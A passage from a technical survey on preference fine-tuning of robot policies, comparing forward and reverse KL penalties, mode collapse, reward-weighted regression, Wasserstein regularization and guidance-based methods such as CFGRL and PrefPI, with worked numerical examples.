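The forward penalty averages over the reference policy, so the part of the objective that depends on $\pi$ is $\sum_a \pi(a)r(a)+\beta\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\log\pi(a)$. The probabilities must add up to one, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero gives $r(a)+\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi(a)=\lambda$, and therefore

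$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(a)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\lambda-r(a)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the only value above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. With two routes, it solves a quadratic equation and is about 1.071 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1.011 at $\beta=0.02$.

| $\beta$ | Right-hand route under reverse KL | Right-hand route under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
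| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0.001 | practically 0% | 0.5% |

As $\beta$ falls, the worse route's share shrinks exponentially under reverse KL, but only roughly in proportion to $\beta$ under forward KL. Under forward KL, a route that trails the best one by $\Delta$ keeps at least a fraction $\beta/(\beta+\Delta)$ of its original share.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this table that forward KL preserves more variety. With two routes, a single number describes the policy, so both penalties can produce every split between 50/50 and 100/0, just at different values of $\beta$. A fair comparison holds the average reward fixed. Add a third, poor route with reward 0.5 and start with all three equally likely. Reverse KL at $\beta=0.1$ gives an average reward of 0.971, and so does forward KL at about $\beta=0.049$:

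| Route | Reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 73% | 83% |
| Good | 0.9 | 27% | 14% |
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.5% | 3% |

Forward KL keeps more of the poor route but gives up half of the good one. When the reference policy uses all routes equally, no policy with the same average reward has higher entropy than the reverse KL optimum.

The floor is a problem when the user wants to eliminate a route. For example, the user may accept the arm swinging toward a colleague once in 10,000 attempts, when it now does so 2% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, reverse KL requires lowering that route's reward by about 0.5 points, while forward KL requires lowering it by about 20.

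Forward KL also doesn't penalize actions that the reference policy never takes, as GX-Chen and colleagues note. Suppose the reward model assigns 1.2 to lifting the arm over the post, which nobody demonstrated. At $\beta=0.02$, the best policy under forward KL does this 92% of the time. The best policy under reverse KL never does, because the penalty would be infinite. If the reward of 1.2 is a mistake, only the reverse penalty keeps the policy from exploiting it.

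This kind of protection can make training unstable when the reference policy has almost no spread. If its actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, shifting the mean by 1 cm produces a KL divergence of 0.5, but if the standard deviation is 1 mm, the same shift produces 50. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept a reference policy's average action fixed and shrank its spread. The penalty and the gradients exploded, and returns fell.

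### Checking which direction the code penalizes

Training code often estimates the KL divergence from samples, and differentiating the estimate can accidentally give the gradient of the KL in the other direction. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, computes $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for each sample and uses $w-1-\log w$ as the penalty. Averaged over the policy's samples, this penalty equals the reverse KL, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists its gradient as that of the forward KL. A team can therefore log the reverse KL while training on the forward KL. The simpler estimate $-\log w$ also has the right average, but differentiating it directly gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty does nothing. Differentiating $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2$ instead gives the correct gradient for the reverse KL.

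Other penalties follow different arithmetic. A Wasserstein penalty, for example, depends on how far the actions move rather than on how their probabilities change.

### A rare good route stays rare

Now suppose the two routes earn the same reward but the reference policy goes left 80% of the time. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for both routes, so it cancels, and the best policy under reverse KL is still 80/20. The forward formula also gives 80/20, and both results hold for any value of $\beta$.

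This helps when the original policy already balances its behaviors. But if the reward ignores direction, the collapsed Push-T policies would keep their rarer direction at 2.4% even with a perfect optimizer.

For a rare route to catch up, it has to earn more. Taking the ratio of two actions under $\pi^*$ and setting it to one gives the value of $\beta$ at which they become equally likely:

$$\beta=\frac{r(a_2)-r(a_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2)}.$$

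If the 20% route is worth 0.1 more than the 80% route, the arm takes both equally often at $\beta = 0.1/\log 4\approx0.072$. It mostly takes the 80% route when $\beta$ is higher and the 20% route when $\beta$ is lower. Both routes remain common only when $\beta$ is near 0.072, so lowering $\beta$ can first make the arm's behavior more diverse and then less diverse.

Some training recipes update the reference policy during training. Zhang and Ba use a moving average of recent policies, which improved math and search results for language models. But a moving reference limits only how fast a repertoire changes, not how much it changes in total. If training reaches the optimum and then adopts it as the new reference, the next round applies the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ again. Five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ produce the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.02$, which is a 99.3/0.7 split in the first example.

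### Why a correct objective can still be narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues use these ratios to argue against the usual objective. They argue that the common description of reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering" comes from fitting simple distributions. A single bell curve cannot match a target with two peaks, so the direction of the divergence determines whether it fits one peak or spreads over both. A flexible model can match the whole target by minimizing either divergence, so the result depends on the shape of the target, which is $\pi^*$ for the reverse penalty.

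That shape is often narrow. The target puts nearly all its weight on the top-scoring answers when rewards differ and $\beta$ is small, and it repeats the bias of the reference policy when rewards are equal. A forward penalty changes the formula for the target but not these two tendencies. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for rewards that vary, the gradient of the forward-penalized objective does not match the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so intuitions about forward KL need not carry over. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) similarly concludes that, for language models, a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty still leaves almost all the probability on the best strategy once the gap between it and the next best is large enough relative to $\beta$.

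GX-Chen and colleagues use "collapse" broadly, because they call a target distribution multimodal only if every high-reward sample has a high probability. By that standard, preserving an 80/20 split between two high-reward behaviors counts as a failure, even though the robot has lost no diversity. Their other point, that small reward gaps have an exponential effect, matters more for someone fine-tuning a robot.

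### Rescaling the reward

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the target becomes flat across all good answers. For each batch of samples:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$. Samples with at least that much reward count as good.
2. Among the good samples, find the one most probable under the reference policy, and call it the anchor $z$.
3. Give every good sample $y$ the new reward $r(z)+\beta\,(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, and leave the other rewards alone.
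4. Train as usual.

In the 80/20 example with equal rewards of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the anchor is a left-hand pass, and the right-hand pass gets a bonus of $0.1\log 4\approx0.14$. Under a reverse KL penalty, this bonus raises the right-hand weight from $0.2e^{10}$ to $0.8e^{10}$, which equals the left-hand weight, so the best policy is 50/50. The correction is exact only for reverse KL. With a forward KL penalty, the same bonus gives 46% left and 54% right.

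GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language and chemical models. They asked a 3-billion-parameter language model to choose randomly between 1 and 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, while many MARA runs gave both about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt with MARA and a forward penalty, compared with 4.0 with GRPO, but its answers did not improve on a measure of difference in meaning. In a drug-design task, MARA found 4% more high-scoring molecules at the looser of two thresholds, but no more structurally different groups.

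Applying MARA to robots raises three problems that did not arise in these tests. First, it needs $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which takes a lot of computation for a diffusion or flow policy. Second, it equalizes density rather than mode shares, so a route with room for many slightly different trajectories will get more of the total probability than a narrow one. Third, it raises the probability of every sample that scores above the threshold $\tau$, however unlikely that sample is under the reference policy. If the swing toward the colleague scores above $\tau$, MARA raises its probability from 2% toward that of the safe route. Applying the bonus to labeled modes, with counts in place of densities, would avoid the first two problems, but GX-Chen and colleagues did not test that version.

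### Collapse on the way to the optimum

The ordinary runs that answered only 1 or only 2 are puzzling if training ends at the optimum the theory describes. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps the base model's split between them. The base model favored 1, so a run that settled on 2 cannot have ended at the optimum.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how training moves instead of where it should stop. They treat the policy as a softmax over finished outcomes and follow the exact gradient of expected reward, with no penalty. Writing $p_i$ for the probability of outcome $i$ and $A_i$ for its reward minus the current average, they get

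$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j .$$

The probability $p_i$ appears on the right because a policy gets more training on behaviors it already produces often. Two equally good routes have the same $A$, so the more common one gains probability faster, and its growth speeds up as its probability rises.

Suppose an arm passes left 48% of the time and right 32%, and hits the post the other 20%. Either pass earns 1 and a collision earns 0. Solving the equations shows that the split between successful left and right passes goes from 60/40 to 75/25 by the time collisions are down to 1%. It reaches 95/5 when collisions are down to 0.01%, which takes about eighty times as long. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth of the lead as exponential, but here it is much slower because $A$ shrinks as the average reward approaches 1. Under these ideal dynamics, a user who stops at 99% success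 would keep both routes.

In practice, training uses a limited number of samples, which makes the loss of diversity worse. A mode with a 2.4% share is missing from 68% of batches of 16 attempts, and those batches cannot reinforce it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards. As a type of solution becomes rare, its chance of being sampled and its expected contribution to the gradient both approach zero. In 14 of 15 comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter model, correct answers became less varied after training.

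### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage of already common outcomes by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. The policy then converges to producing each outcome in proportion to its reward, whatever the starting split. For example, two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 end up with probabilities of 52.6% and 47.4%. In practice, they estimate the probability from how often the outcome occurs within a group of samples, with a lower limit so that one rare success does not produce a very large update.

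The experiments covered small grid worlds, a 4-billion-parameter language model and a chemical model. The language model had to find as many valid hypotheses as possible for a set of observations. It recovered 44% of the valid causal graphs, compared with 16% under ordinary GRPO, and 90% of the valid block structures, compared with 32%. The causal-graph result depended heavily on the settings, falling to 18% with groups of four samples. In one grid world, two goals had equal rewards, but one could be reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. Ordinary training kept only the goal with 35 paths, while the scaled version kept both but used only a few paths to each.

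The method has a basic problem for robots trained on preferences, because its result depends on the zero point of the reward, which preference comparisons don't determine. Adding 10 to the reward of both routes changes the split between them from 52.6/47.4 to 50.2/49.8, and subtracting 0.9 changes it to 100/0, so someone has to choose the zero point. Sinha and colleagues also say that the method does not directly apply to algorithms with a learned value estimate, such as PPO, which the robot method DPPO relies on. They have not extended it to continuous outcomes either, so a robot would need mode labels.

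### Telling a narrow target from a failed search

If the best policy under the objective is narrow, a better optimizer will only reach it sooner, so the reward, the penalty or the reference policy has to change. Those changes may be unnecessary if the best policy is broad but training fails to find it.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows both failures in a model small enough to solve exactly. The model generates sequences of three symbols, which are valid if the first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are valid. In one version, each symbol after the first could depend only on the one before it, so the model could not represent the ideal policy. It put 97% of its probability on three sequences at $\beta=0.2$ and on one sequence at $\beta=0.1$. In another version, the model could represent the ideal policy, but training from the base model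 still collapsed for small $\beta$. Starting instead from a solution trained at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. For a robot, this suggests lowering $\beta$ in stages while keeping the original policy as the reference.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL. They measure the policy's distance from a target, the base model restricted to correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss a different distance, so the two claims need not conflict. When the policy cannot match the target exactly, the direction of the KL matters again, and forward KL covers more of the target. However, a limited model that covers more of the target can fail often. In Dymetman's restricted model, the best fit under forward KL produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. It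 is unclear how closely robot policies can match such a target.

Training can lose modes that the objective would keep. As one fix, d'Aliberti and colleagues store the first correct example of each solution type and keep training on all the stored examples equally, so the policy doesn't have to rediscover them. On a graph-coloring task with a half-billion-parameter model, the chance that two correct answers differed was 0.003 after ordinary training and 0.711 with the stored examples.

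A team can estimate the target before training anything. Under reverse KL, $\pi^*$ is a reweighted version of the reference policy, so the rollouts from the baseline check will do. Score each one and compute, for every mode $m$,

$$\text{predicted share of } m=\frac{\sum_{i\in m}e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{i}e^{r_i/\beta}} .$$

If this estimate predicts a 70/30 split but the trained policy is at 99/1, the search has probably failed, whereas a prediction of 99/1 means the objective itself is narrow. The estimate is rough for diffusion and flow policies because their training penalty is usually a bound on the true KL, and it becomes unreliable when $\beta$ is so small that a few rollouts carry most of the weight.

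The spread of scores within each mode matters here, as well as the average. Suppose left-hand passes average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and right-hand passes average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.15, with both sets of scores roughly bell-shaped. At $\beta=0.1$ the predicted split is 50/50. At $\beta=0.05$ the right-hand side gets 88%, because its best passes outscore the best on the left.

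### Choosing beta

A value of $\beta$ copied from another project means little, because reward and $\beta$ affect the optimum only through their ratio. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Some code rescales rewards without making this obvious. GRPO, for example, normally divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. If half the rewards in a group are 1.0 and half are 0.9, that deviation is 0.05, so a nominal $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like 0.005. The effect grows as the rewards become more similar. *GARDO* (2025), which fine-tunes image generators, reports that removing this division reduced exploitation of flaws in the reward.

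Label noise sets a sensible lower limit on $\beta$. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the better route only 52.5% of the time. If people are indifferent between the two routes and the team collects 150 direct comparisons, the estimated gap will typically be off by about $2/\sqrt{150}\approx0.16$. At $\beta=0.02$, an error of that size makes one route more than 3,000 times as likely as the other. If $\beta$ is at least as large as the error, that ratio is at most about three.

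For a reward that only records success or failure, Dymetman gives a formula for the starting point. If the reference policy succeeds with probability $A$ and the goal is a success rate of $\mu$, then

$$\frac1\beta=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-A}{A}.$$

Going from 60% to 95% requires $\beta\approx0.39$, and going from 60% to 99% requires about 0.24. These values assume an ideal optimizer, so real training may need a somewhat smaller penalty.

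The next step is to sweep $\beta$ around that starting point, for instance at 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and to include a run with no penalty. Each value needs several random seeds. Saving checkpoints is useful because a run with a small $\beta$ may have reached a good compromise early in training and then lost it.

A useful plot puts success on the horizontal axis and conditional mode entropy on the vertical one, with the original policy as an extra point. If the aim is speed, average reward can replace success. In the two-route example, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the average reward from 0.952 to 0.973 and lowers the entropy from 1.00 to 0.84. Lowering it further to 0.02 raises the reward by another 0.026, less than 3%, but reduces the entropy to 0.06 because the policy now rarely takes the second route.

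The curve will not always have such a convenient bend. d'Aliberti and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3 on a half-billion-parameter language model. On a planning task, the strongest penalty kept almost all the variety, and the model solved 83% of problems at least once in eight tries. On an algebra task, the same penalty cut the share of problems solved in eight tries to 21%, and the correct answers were still nearly all alike.

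There is little evidence from robots on this trade-off. Simsir and Oguz came closest to a sweep when they ran their steering method on a simulated obstacle-avoidance task with several limits on how far it could move from the original noise. DSRL, their comparison method, ended up mostly taking one path.

One can pick a value by setting the lowest acceptable success rate and taking the highest-entropy run that meets it. The same rule makes it fair to compare reverse KL with forward KL, or a penalty with no penalty. *iADD* (2026) does this for image generators, comparing diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity, and found that a method without a KL penalty beat one with it. More entropy is not always better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL on math problems, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers too random.

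Before settling on a run, it is worth checking the counts for each mode, then testing the chosen policy again with fresh rollouts. With twenty noisy results, some of the best one's lead is usually luck, and a second test will show how much.

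## Retraining on the better rollouts: reward-weighted regression and guidance

The simplest way to apply a preference is to keep the imitation loss and change how much each example counts. The policy makes a batch of attempts, someone scores them, and the policy then trains on them with larger weights on the better ones. This doesn't require the probability of an action chunk, which takes a lot of computation for a flow policy.

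Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, developed the method for robot arms before diffusion policies existed. Their simulated arms had to learn which motor commands would give the hand a desired acceleration. An arm with spare joints can do this in infinitely many ways, and the average of two working commands may not work. They therefore trained many small linear controllers, each for a range of joint positions and speeds narrow enough that averages do work. A reward for staying close to a default command then led all the controllers to a consistent solution. The method was originally used to choose one movement out of many, which helps explain why it can reduce the diversity of a policy's behavior.

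### Weighting the examples

For a flow policy, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[w(o,a)\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,o)-(a-z)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where the weight $w$ is positive and grows with reward. A weight of 2 has the same effect as putting the example in the dataset twice. A network that fits this loss perfectly therefore produces each action in proportion to $w$ times its frequency in the data, as Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*. If the data come from the reference policy and $w=e^{r/\beta}$, the result is the best policy under a reverse KL penalty, even though the code contains no penalty. Diffusion policies can put the same weight on the noise-guessing loss, and *RoboFFT* (2026) uses such a version as a simple baseline for fine-tuning robots.

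A small $\beta$ leaves little data to learn from. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the effective sample size is about $e^{-s^2/\beta^2}$ times the number of rollouts. For 150 rollouts, that is about 55 at $\beta=s$ and about three at $\beta=s/2$. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) chose a different method for *π\*0.6*, a VLA that learns partly from its own attempts, because weighted regression discards or heavily discounts much of the data.

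The loss also weights attempts from different starting situations against each other. If the cube sometimes starts right next to the plate, attempts from there are fast whatever the arm does, so they get most of the weight and the policy trains mainly on easy starts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies*, Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi (2025) trained a simulated unicycle with this loss. Performance fell on some tasks when the weights depended very strongly on reward, and they suspected this was why. In the extreme case, the single best attempt gets all the weight, and the policy repeats it regardless of what it observes. Their second method, which compares only attempts from the same start and scores them with a learned reward, did better on all six rewards they tried.

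### Why repetition narrows the policy

Offline training uses one fixed dataset. Its target is the data distribution times $w$, and more epochs only bring the network closer to that target. Online training collects new attempts from the updated policy and weights those, so the weights multiply. After $n$ perfect rounds,

$$p_n(a)\propto w(a)^n\,p_0(a).$$

Say the two routes past the post start out equally common, with weights of 1 and 0.9. The weaker route's share after $n$ rounds is $0.9^n/(1+0.9^n)$:

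| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the weaker route | 50% | 47% | 37% | 26% | 11% | 0.5% |

A tester comparing one round with the next would hardly notice the change. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) relate this process to the KL penalty in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They study models that retrain on whichever of their own outputs people pick. When people choose from very many candidates, $t$ rounds give the same result as one optimization with a reverse KL penalty at $\beta=1/t$. The equivalent penalty therefore weakens with each round, as it does when training keeps replacing its reference policy.

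Fan and colleagues prove that if one output has the highest weight, online training converges to producing only that output. Pfrommer and colleagues use the same result but consider this convergence desirable for control, because the robot ends up with the best trajectory for each observation. Their view is reasonable only when the reward covers everything the user cares about and the surroundings stay the same.

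Routes with exactly equal rewards all survive in theory, as Ferbach and colleagues show, just as they do under a KL penalty. But exact ties are rare when the reward is a completion time, and even tied routes disappear by chance if each round uses few rollouts. Suppose a policy trains on only 16 rollouts per round and reproduces their mix of routes exactly. The probability that two of its attempts take different routes then falls by a sixteenth of its current value each round on average, from 50% at the start to 26% after ten rounds and 14% after twenty. Biologists call this process genetic drift.

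Mixing original data into every round prevents a behavior from disappearing completely. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.9, the weaker route settles at 30% if a tenth of the training data is original and at 47% if half is. Mixing also preserves unwanted behavior. If the arm swings toward the colleague in 2% of the original data, a one-tenth share of that data keeps the rate at 0.2% or higher unless someone removes those examples first. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes mixing as only a partial remedy and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards. At the post, that could mean favoring left passes in one round and right passes in the next.

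### Charging for distance moved

Fan and colleagues keep the online weighting and add a penalty based on the Wasserstein-2 distance, $W_2$. Its square is the smallest average squared distance that samples have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With the routes 20 cm apart, moving the right-hand half of the passes to the left gives $W_2^2=\tfrac12\cdot20^2=200$ cm², while shifting every pass outward by 1 cm gives 1 cm². Reverse KL differs much less between the two changes. If the passes on each side have a standard deviation of 1 cm, it is 0.69 for losing the right-hand route and 0.5 for the shift.

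So this penalty mainly protects modes that lie far apart. Two ways round a thin cable may differ by only a centimeter and get almost no protection, however much the choice of side matters. With an exact $W_2^2$ penalty on expected reward, it would also be best to move either all of the passes or none, because moving half as many halves both the reward gained and the penalty.

Computing $W_2$ exactly is impractical for a large flow model, but Fan and colleagues derive an upper bound:

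$$W_2^2(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le e^{2L}\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim\pi}\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\big\|^2dt .$$

Imagine starting both flows from the same noise. Wherever their velocities differ, the two samples move apart, and the reference flow can then stretch the gap by a factor of up to $e^L$. The constant $L$ limits how sharply the reference velocity changes from one point to the next. The integral needs only the velocities of the two networks, so it can go straight into the loss:

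$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(a)\,\big\|v_\theta-(a-z)\big\|^2+\alpha\,\big\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2\Big].$$

The bound may be very loose when a robot can take several routes. A flow that sends neighboring noise samples to different sides of a post must change direction sharply at the border, which makes $L$ large. At $L=5$, the factor $e^{2L}$ is about 22,000, so a small penalty term guarantees little about the true distance, though it still restrains the policy in practice.

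For weights $w=e^{\tau r}$, Fan and colleagues give the distribution after $N$ rounds as

$$p_N(a)\propto p_0(a)\,\exp\Big(\tau N r(a)-\kappa\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}D_n(a)\Big),$$

where $D_n(a)$ is the average squared gap between the two velocities on the way to $a$ after round $n$, and $\kappa$ is proportional to $\alpha$. The penalty accumulates along with the reward, so a route stops gaining ground once its extra penalty per round matches its extra reward. Without the penalty, only the reward term would keep growing.

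The derivation has a weak step. It assumes that adding a term to the loss multiplies the learned distribution by the exponential of minus that term, and the support for this comes from analogies with energy-based models and Bayesian inference. For a squared loss one can solve for the best velocity directly. At each noisy point it is

$$v^*=\frac{\bar w\,v_w+\alpha\,v_{\text{ref}}}{\bar w+\alpha},$$

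where $v_w$ is the velocity that the weighted data alone would teach and $\bar w$ is the average weight at that point. Both formulas pull the policy toward the reference as $\alpha$ grows, but the exponential one is not a reliable way to predict the share of each mode.

In the second formula, only the ratio of $\bar w$ to $\alpha$ matters, so multiplying every weight by the same factor changes the effective strength of the penalty. Adding a constant to every reward has this effect. With $\tau=10$, adding 1 to every reward makes the weights 22,000 times larger and practically switches the penalty off. Preference comparisons don't determine that constant, so the training code should normalize the weights.

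All of the experiments used images. In one, the reward asked a model of handwritten digits to produce only even numbers. The unpenalized model collapsed, although any even digit could earn nearly the full reward, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.8 restored variety at little cost. In an image-compression task, sweeping $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 traced a curve on which a higher reward meant a greater distance from the original model. The last experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large image generator, to match its text prompts more closely:

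| Model | Match to the prompt | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7 | 4.8 |
| Online weighting | 33.6 | 3.5 |
| Online weighting with the penalty | 35.5 | 4.2 |

The penalty improved both the reward and the diversity score, so collapse was probably limiting the reward in this case as well. The diversity score is the average distance between image embeddings and does not count modes, so a team that uses the method on a robot will have to test whether it keeps both routes past a post.

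### Guidance as an adjustable preference

Weighted regression fixes the strength of the preference during training. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, leaves it adjustable while the robot runs. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) turned it into a way of improving policies in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. Their method, CFGRL, has three steps:

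1. Label each action in the data as good if it leads to at least the average outcome for its situation.
2. Train one network on all the data with the label as an extra input, and hide the label in 10% of the examples.
3. At each step of generating an action, combine the network's velocities with and without the label:

$$v=v_{\text{no label}}+g\,\big(v_{\text{good}}-v_{\text{no label}}\big).$$

The number $g$ is the guidance strength. Bayes' rule shows what it does. The ratio of the two distributions the network has learned is

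$$\frac{\pi(a\mid\text{good})}{\pi(a)}=\frac{P(\text{good}\mid a)}{P(\text{good})},$$

so the difference between the velocities points toward actions that are more likely to be good. Multiplying that difference by $g$ raises the ratio to the power $g$, and the ideal result is

$$\pi_g(a)\propto\pi(a)\,P(\text{good}\mid a)^g .$$

At $g=0$ the policy behaves as before, at $g=1$ it imitates the good examples, and at higher values it exaggerates whatever sets them apart. The exponent $g$ has the same effect as the number of rounds in repeated weighting. If left passes are always good and right passes are good 90% of the time, $g=20$ leaves the right-hand route with the same 11% as twenty rounds. Unlike repeated weighting, guidance does not overwrite the original behavior during training, so lowering $g$ brings the route back. A tester can also plot success against mode entropy by varying $g$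 on a single trained network.

Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with weighted regression in simulation, using the same estimates of how good each action was. On a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, CFGRL succeeded 50% of the time and weighted regression of a diffusion policy 16%. On one large maze, weighted regression did better, with 98% success compared with 75% for CFGRL.

The strength $g$ should have made no difference in these tests, because an action either beats the average or does not. $P(\text{good}\mid a)$ is therefore always 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this and report that changing $g$ helped anyway.

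A likely reason is that networks learn smooth distributions without sharp cutoffs. Suppose the arm lifts a cube to 15 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the good lifts average 16 cm with the same spread. If the network represents both as bell curves, $g=5$ gives a bell curve centered on 20 cm, a height almost absent from the data. If the good lifts have a standard deviation of 0.8 cm instead, the result centers on 17 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Guidance can therefore produce new behavior and reduce variety at the same time. Amin and colleagues warn that high guidance strengths push actions into the corners of their range.

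Amin and colleagues gave a similar label to *π\*0.6*, which they tested on a real robot, and trained it on demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, it completed more than twice as many tasks in the same time and failed about half as often.

Some newer systems apply guidance differently, which could cause problems when several routes are possible. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) generates one complete action chunk with the label and one without, both from the same starting noise, then combines them once at the end. If the unlabeled chunk passes the post 10 cm to the right and the labeled one passes it 10 cm to the left, $g=1.5$ sends the arm 20 cm to the left. Combining velocities at every step instead lets later steps adjust to where the sample has gone.

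### From a user's picks to a new behavior

PrefPI, which Rho and colleagues used to speed up their cube-moving arm, relies on a user's picks instead of the estimate of how good each action is that CFGRL needs. In each round, the policy makes $N$ attempts and the user picks the best $m$. One branch of the network trains on these preferred rollouts, and the other trains on every successful rollout from all rounds so far. The branches share weights, and a marker in front of the written instruction selects the preferred one. Guidance combines the two branches, usually at a strength of 5 in the VLA experiments, and the combined policy makes the next batch of attempts.

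To see why this follows the user's taste, suppose each rollout has a hidden value $U$ to the user. The user picks a rollout when fewer than $m$ others beat it. A better rollout has fewer rivals above it, so its chance of being picked, $h(U)$, never falls as $U$ rises. The preferred rollouts then follow the policy's own distribution $p$ multiplied by $h(U)$, and guidance turns this into

$$p_g\propto p\,h(U)^g,\qquad \frac{d}{dg}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_g}[U]=\mathrm{Cov}_{p_g}\big(U,\log h(U)\big)\ge 0 .$$

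The covariance cannot be negative because $U$ and $\log h(U)$ rise together. More guidance therefore never lowers the average value to the user, at least in this idealized setting. Rho and colleagues note that the real algorithm differs from this setting because the second branch learns from accumulated successes, not from the current policy alone.

The formula also explains less of the method's effect than it seems to. When a user picks 16 of 40 rollouts, a rollout at the edge of the top quarter has about a 98% chance of being picked. Since $h$ is nearly constant within the top quarter, even a strength of 5 barely favors the very best rollouts. The large shifts that Rho and colleagues measured probably depend heavily on the smooth extrapolation in the lifting example and on the new picks in every round.

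These are their results with π0.5, in simulation on LIBERO and on a real arm:

| Task | Preference | Change | Rollouts judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LIBERO tasks | Faster | 25–38% faster | 400 per task |
| LIBERO, bowl to stove | Lift higher | 65% higher | 320 |
| LIBERO, push plate | Push farther to one side | 106% farther | 200 |
| Real arm, cube to plate | Lift higher | 10.7 to 19.8 cm | 150 |

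The paper's introduction seems to describe larger shifts for the LIBERO detours, from about 15 to 37 cm in height and from 4 to 12 cm sideways. On the real arm, a preference for throwing the cube farther increased the distance about 4.5 times. Three more rounds of the lifting preference added only 0.6 cm.

On the real arm, the success rate mostly stayed as high with the lifting and throwing preferences as with the speed preference. In simulation, it generally stayed above 90% only early on, while the policy made about the first half of its eventual shift. Pushing the policy further lowered the success rate by 20–30%, which is another reason to save checkpoints.

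### When plain filtering is enough

Rho and colleagues ran their equal-label comparison of PrefPI with four other methods on RoboMimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The method most similar to PrefPI was repeated filtering, which trains only on the preferred rollouts and is therefore weighted regression with weights of 1 and 0. The others were DPO, the noise-steering method DSRL, and FDPP, which applies reinforcement learning to a learned reward.

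When the initial policy rarely or never showed the preferred behavior, filtering and DSRL barely changed the policy, and DPO changed it less than PrefPI did. PrefPI produced the largest shift on two tasks, where the preferences concerned a can's final location and speed. On the third, where the preference was for a wider detour on the way to an object, FDPP produced a larger detour and succeeded more often than PrefPI, whose success rate fell to roughly 30%. However, FDPP used about twice as many rollouts and made no meaningful progress on speed.

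The ranking changed when the policies already succeeded about half the time and the only preference was for success. In that setting, filtering did slightly better than PrefPI on two of the three tasks. If the rollouts already contain what the user wants, imitating the good ones is enough and avoids the risks of extrapolation. Guidance is useful when even the best rollout is not good enough.

### The cost of starting from a narrow policy

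On the task where PrefPI did badly, the initial policy hardly varied. Its detour averaged 1.90 cm over 250 rollouts, with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm. If a user keeps the 40% of rollouts with the largest detours, their average is only about 0.02 cm above the overall average, which leaves guidance almost no difference to amplify. On the real arm, the standard deviation of lifting height was about 27% of the average, and keeping the top 40% would produce a difference of almost 3 cm.

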